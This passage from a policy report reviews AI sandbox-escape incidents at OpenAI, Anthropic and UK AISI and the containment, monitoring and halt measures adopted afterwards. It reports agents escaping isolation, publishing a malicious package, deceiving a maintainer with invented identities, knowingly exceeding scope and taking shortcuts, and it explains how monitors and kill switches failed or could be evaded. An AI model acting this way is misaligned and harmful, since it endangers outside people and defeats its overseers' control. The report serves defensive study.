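| The prompt set no scope and wrongly said there was no internet | Anthropic | Scope in every prompt, worded as instructions |
| The task had no permitted solution, or seemed to have none | Anthropic, UK AISI | Checks that the task can be solved |

### Closing the connection

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first suspended all runs of its most capable models on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting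 service would no longer be enough to reach the internet, as it had been in July with the package store.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes moving training and evaluation offline. Models in training now use a stored version of the web, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

This partly answers a criticism from Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI. He told The Stack that the July sandbox's access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches and stores outside content, was "entirely unnecessary". He was right that agents don't need a live route to the outside, but without one, someone has to copy in the software they need beforehand.

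Anthropic had to address its contractors' systems as well as its own. It now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

In a security drive that began in April, the company had already set its own computing clusters to the same default, blocking all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By its own account, the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

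Anthropic's contractors must verify the configuration before each evaluation, which addresses the misunderstanding with Irregular. But reading the settings may not be enough, because they show only the intended behavior. Lu recommends an independent verifier that tries a forbidden connection and then checks a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether the control blocked it.

UK AISI still allows internet access in its tests, but staff must now actively justify it, and the institute is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges. The rule helps mainly because a test stays closed unless someone decides to open it. It would have done less to prevent the July incident if staff had written a justification, and they could have, because the institute had a reason for the open connection and had once judged the risk acceptable. Justifications therefore need to expire when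 a stronger model arrives.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In its August 18 post, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring.

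The pause covered only one kind of training on one group of models. Some of the restrictions lasted longer than two weeks. When OpenAI published the post, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI had already suspended staff access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, according to its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company restored limited access after adding monitoring that followed whole runs, among other changes. The post came out on July 20, the day responders connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in, which had come from tests without such monitoring.

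The second pause is the best public evidence on whether the new safeguards work. On September 20, an internal research model in training exploited a configuration error to ask a chatbot on the internet a question. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

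The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. In the spring, agents had been reaching the internet for about a month before a security tool raised the alarm.

The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The model did little harm in that time, but one that attempted more might have done a great deal.

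The isolation had also failed, about a month after OpenAI announced stronger network controls. In August the company said it had only "started implementing" its new requirements, so the environment may not have met them yet. After the failure, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November account of its safeguards.

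OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents the September incident as an example of monitoring that detected a breach of isolation. That description is fair for the alert itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments could not be breached.

### Watching a run

OpenAI said publicly in August that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads" (Fortune, 2026). These included staff use of its best models and its main reinforcement learning runs. The ExploitGym runs had no such monitoring, although they combined a hacking task with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had apparently judged risk by what a model could reach, and it believed these agents could reach very little.

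By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the course of the whole run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. By November, it was monitoring everything its most capable research models produced.

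Anthropic's monitor can act without waiting for a person. When it detects that a model is aggressively probing the test environment, is trying to escape or has unexpected internet access, it blocks the model's action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. This protects outsiders better than an alert alone, because an agent can publish a malicious package in seconds, and staff who learn about it half an hour later can only try to clean up.

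Monitors have a drawback in hacking tests, where much legitimate behavior looks like an escape attempt. A monitor that is too sensitive will end legitimate runs. Evaluators who record those runs as failures will underestimate the model, much as they would by counting refusals as failures, so interrupted runs need their own category in the results. Anthropic reduces the problem by telling testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can distinguish an attack on the practice server from an attack on anything else.

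Anthropic also tells its contractors to monitor the model's reasoning along with its actions and network traffic. Reading the reasoning helps when an agent states its intentions, as many did in July, but it can also mislead the monitor. In the PyPI incident, Anthropic's monitor caught far more when it could not read the reasoning, so it would be sensible to add a second monitor that sees only the actions.

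Monitoring during training also risks teaching a model to avoid whatever the monitor punishes. Anthropic adapted its monitor for training to reduce the incentive to do this. Lu suggests silent monitoring, in which findings go to people or authorized controls but never to the agent.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI's halt system, Control Room, connects all the work that models do on the company's research systems. It can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The cutoff happens in the service that generates the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into a program. If Control Room goes down, the output of the most capable research models also stops. 日本時事新聞 reports that temporarily stored permissions cause the delay and that OpenAI is working to eliminate it.

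A single register of running models would have helped OpenAI find and shut down the last version of the research model, which took until July 29. A quick, reliable cutoff would also address the failure of the automatic shutdown in September.

The ability to stop a run in 35 seconds would not have helped on June 27, when the on-call staff advised letting the run continue, because the 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule decides to stop. OpenAI now says that a model's work pauses automatically if the model is detected on the internet, so staff who may be tired or reluctant to lose an expensive run no longer have to make that decision. People will still have to judge many other warnings.

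Control Room also acts on the model's output, but a program the agent has already started may keep running without further output. Lu's coordinated shutdown would use protected records to find everything an agent has started, scheduled or delegated, cancel that work and revoke its permissions.

### A second boundary around the first

If a tester switches off a model's safeguards and relies on one sandbox, nothing else contains the model if the sandbox fails. Lu proposes nested containment, which puts the sandbox inside a second boundary that is enforced separately.

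The inner sandbox holds the agents, their tools and their data. Testers can relax controls there to see what a model does without them, but they keep the outer boundary fully in force. The monitors, network rules and records of the run are between the two boundaries, where no agent can change them. Testers can also put imitations of outside systems in this middle zone, so that an agent that escapes the sandbox can explore and attack them without affecting anyone.

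This lets testers continue a run and keep watching after the agent escapes across the inner boundary. They have to stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary, if it reaches a limit they set in advance, or if they can no longer monitor what it is doing.

Under nested containment, OpenAI's package store would have been in the middle zone, with no outside connection. Mythos 5 could have uploaded its malicious package to an imitation registry there, and Anthropic would have learned the same thing about the model without putting outsiders at risk.

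A second boundary adds much less protection if it shares a weakness with the first. Suppose each has a one in 100 chance of containing a flaw that an agent can use. If the flaws are unrelated, both boundaries will fail in about one design in 10,000. If both depend on the same setting or software, the chance that both fail may be close to one in 100.

OpenAI's new arrangement has three layers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break through. According to OpenAI's October post, they have found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

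Those flaws are similar to the July failures, and OpenAI found them in an environment it had rebuilt to prevent such failures. Finding them in an exercise is much better than learning about them from a victim. But the exercise doesn't rule out a fourth kind of flaw, and the next model may be better at finding one.

Anthropic asks its contractors to run a smaller version of this exercise with the model they are about to test. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally it all happens inside a second sandbox. The exercise is a good way to test the capability assumption because it uses the new model instead of an estimate based on older ones. But it works only if the model makes a real attempt. Mythos 5.2 often refused to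 try in UK AISI's December test, and evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the sandbox would have held.

### How realistic a test has to be

A sealed test can underestimate a model that lacks the right tools, and the model may notice that the test is artificial. A connected test avoids some of these problems, and the evaluator benefits from the realism, but much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. That is a strong reason to make the evaluator justify the connection.

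How much realism a test needs depends on what it measures. To find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, testers need realistic defenses, but they can build those inside a sealed range without a connection to the real internet. A model that thinks the network is fake may attack it just as hard, or harder. But in tests of conduct, a model may act differently if it thinks that nobody can get hurt or that someone is checking its behavior. This makes the case for a live connection stronger in tests of conduct, but an unexpected result there could be an attack on a real person.

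A stored copy of the web is a reasonable compromise for many tests. Agents can read documentation and get software from it, and testers can remove published solutions, which would have prevented Kimi K3's shortcut. Every model also sees the same web, so scores are easier to compare. But with a stored copy, there is nobody to reply to an email or review a code change. UK AISI would not have learned from such a test that Mythos 5 was willing to invent identities to deceive a maintainer, unless the institute had also simulated the maintainer.

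Network controls that allow some sites and block others have a similar limitation. GitHub is a normal place to download tools, but the UK agent also tried to plant malicious code there. Blocking the site makes the test less realistic, while allowing unrestricted access permits the attack. A control that lets agents download but not post would be more useful than a list of approved sites, although it would still prevent some things a human attacker could do.

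Anthropic's condition for live access is that testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is a sensible requirement. OpenAI's training environment in September would have failed it because the halt did not work, even though the detection did.

Sealing the tests also delays a model's first contact with real systems. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for stricter controls during that stage: the models haven't finished their safety training, research sometimes involves very large groups of agents, and models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. After a safety review, employees start using the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change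 in risk.

So staff use becomes, in effect, the first realistic test. Employees using OpenAI's long-running model had already encountered failures that did not appear in the earlier evaluations. Close monitoring matters at least as much during staff use as in the sandbox.

### Clear instructions and solvable tasks

Some of the most useful changes take almost no effort. Anthropic now requires every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It also wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access".

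A factual statement about the connection can turn out to be false, as it did in Irregular's tests, whereas an instruction applies whether the connection is open or closed. In replays, Mythos 5 also responded much better to instructions than to factual statements.

Stating the scope of a capability test need not make it easier or harder. An agent that gets the flag by attacking someone else's server has not validly passed, so forbidding the attack rules out only an invalid solution. If the extra wording makes a model too cautious to take permitted actions, evaluators can detect this by running the same sealed task with and without that wording.

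Instructions alone are still a weak barrier. Reminders about scope soon lost much of their effect in Anthropic's replays, and many of OpenAI's agents knowingly went out of scope.

Anthropic now asks for confirmation that a task is solvable in principle, and UK AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. These checks should remove a common reason for agents to look for other routes, but they are difficult for the hardest tests because evaluators want some tasks that nobody has yet solved. Removing every unsolved task from ExploitGym would have made the test safer but much less informative about the strongest models.

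Anthropic's experience with training tasks shows how much work such checks involve. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were fixed. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

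A check before the test can't detect a task that breaks later, as happened in two of Anthropic's four incidents. Evaluators also need to check that the target still works while the agent is attacking it.

Giving every agent a working way to quit would help. Anthropic's research model readily used one in replays. Anthropic published that result nine days after its rules for contractors, whose main requirements don't include a way to give up. A quit command works both for tasks that break midway and for tasks that nobody knows how to solve, so it covers the cases that advance checks miss. Some models may quit too early, which would lower their scores, but evaluators can count those runs separately.

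### Safety cases and outside assessors

On September 28, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed using safety cases to decide whether training should continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models.

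Ideally that documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It says that AI will be hard to analyze as rigorously as an aircraft because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI has published early guidelines covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents, so reports that it has introduced safety cases are somewhat premature.

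Even an imperfect safety case would make designers write down their capability assumptions. A safety case for ExploitGym would have had to claim that agents could not take control of the package store or communicate through it. Anyone who had seen the message board in late May could then have pointed out that agents could communicate through the store.

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in accepting it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. According to EconoTimes, the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

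OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If they can examine how staff respond to alerts, the pilot would fill a large gap in the August investigation, whose terms did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

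### Requirements from governments

So far, most of these changes are voluntary. The European Commission may be the first regulator to examine whether the law already required some of them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers took effect on August 2, after the July incidents.

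The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes this kind of testing from the Act. The argument is stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack. If the lawyers are right, the Act would apply least during this kind of testing, when a developer has switched off a model's safeguards and doesn't yet know it as well as it later will.

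OpenAI's own compliance policy has a similar gap. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how OpenAI meets its obligations under Californian and EU law, applies to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The July agents arguably circumvented oversight, but much other internal testing falls outside the policy.

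In the United States, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The White House named them on December 3 as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The commitment is part of a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. It matters a good deal whether the audits will cover tests run by contractors such as Irregular, because Anthropic failed to examine those tests in its own security drive.

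In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also jointly published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

In November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which would make some of these reforms compulsory for OpenAI. The company also faces a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack.

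Governments also have reasons to want earlier warning. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website that publishes Medicare statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This may lead to more disclosures, but OpenAI still makes the final decision about incidents it caused.
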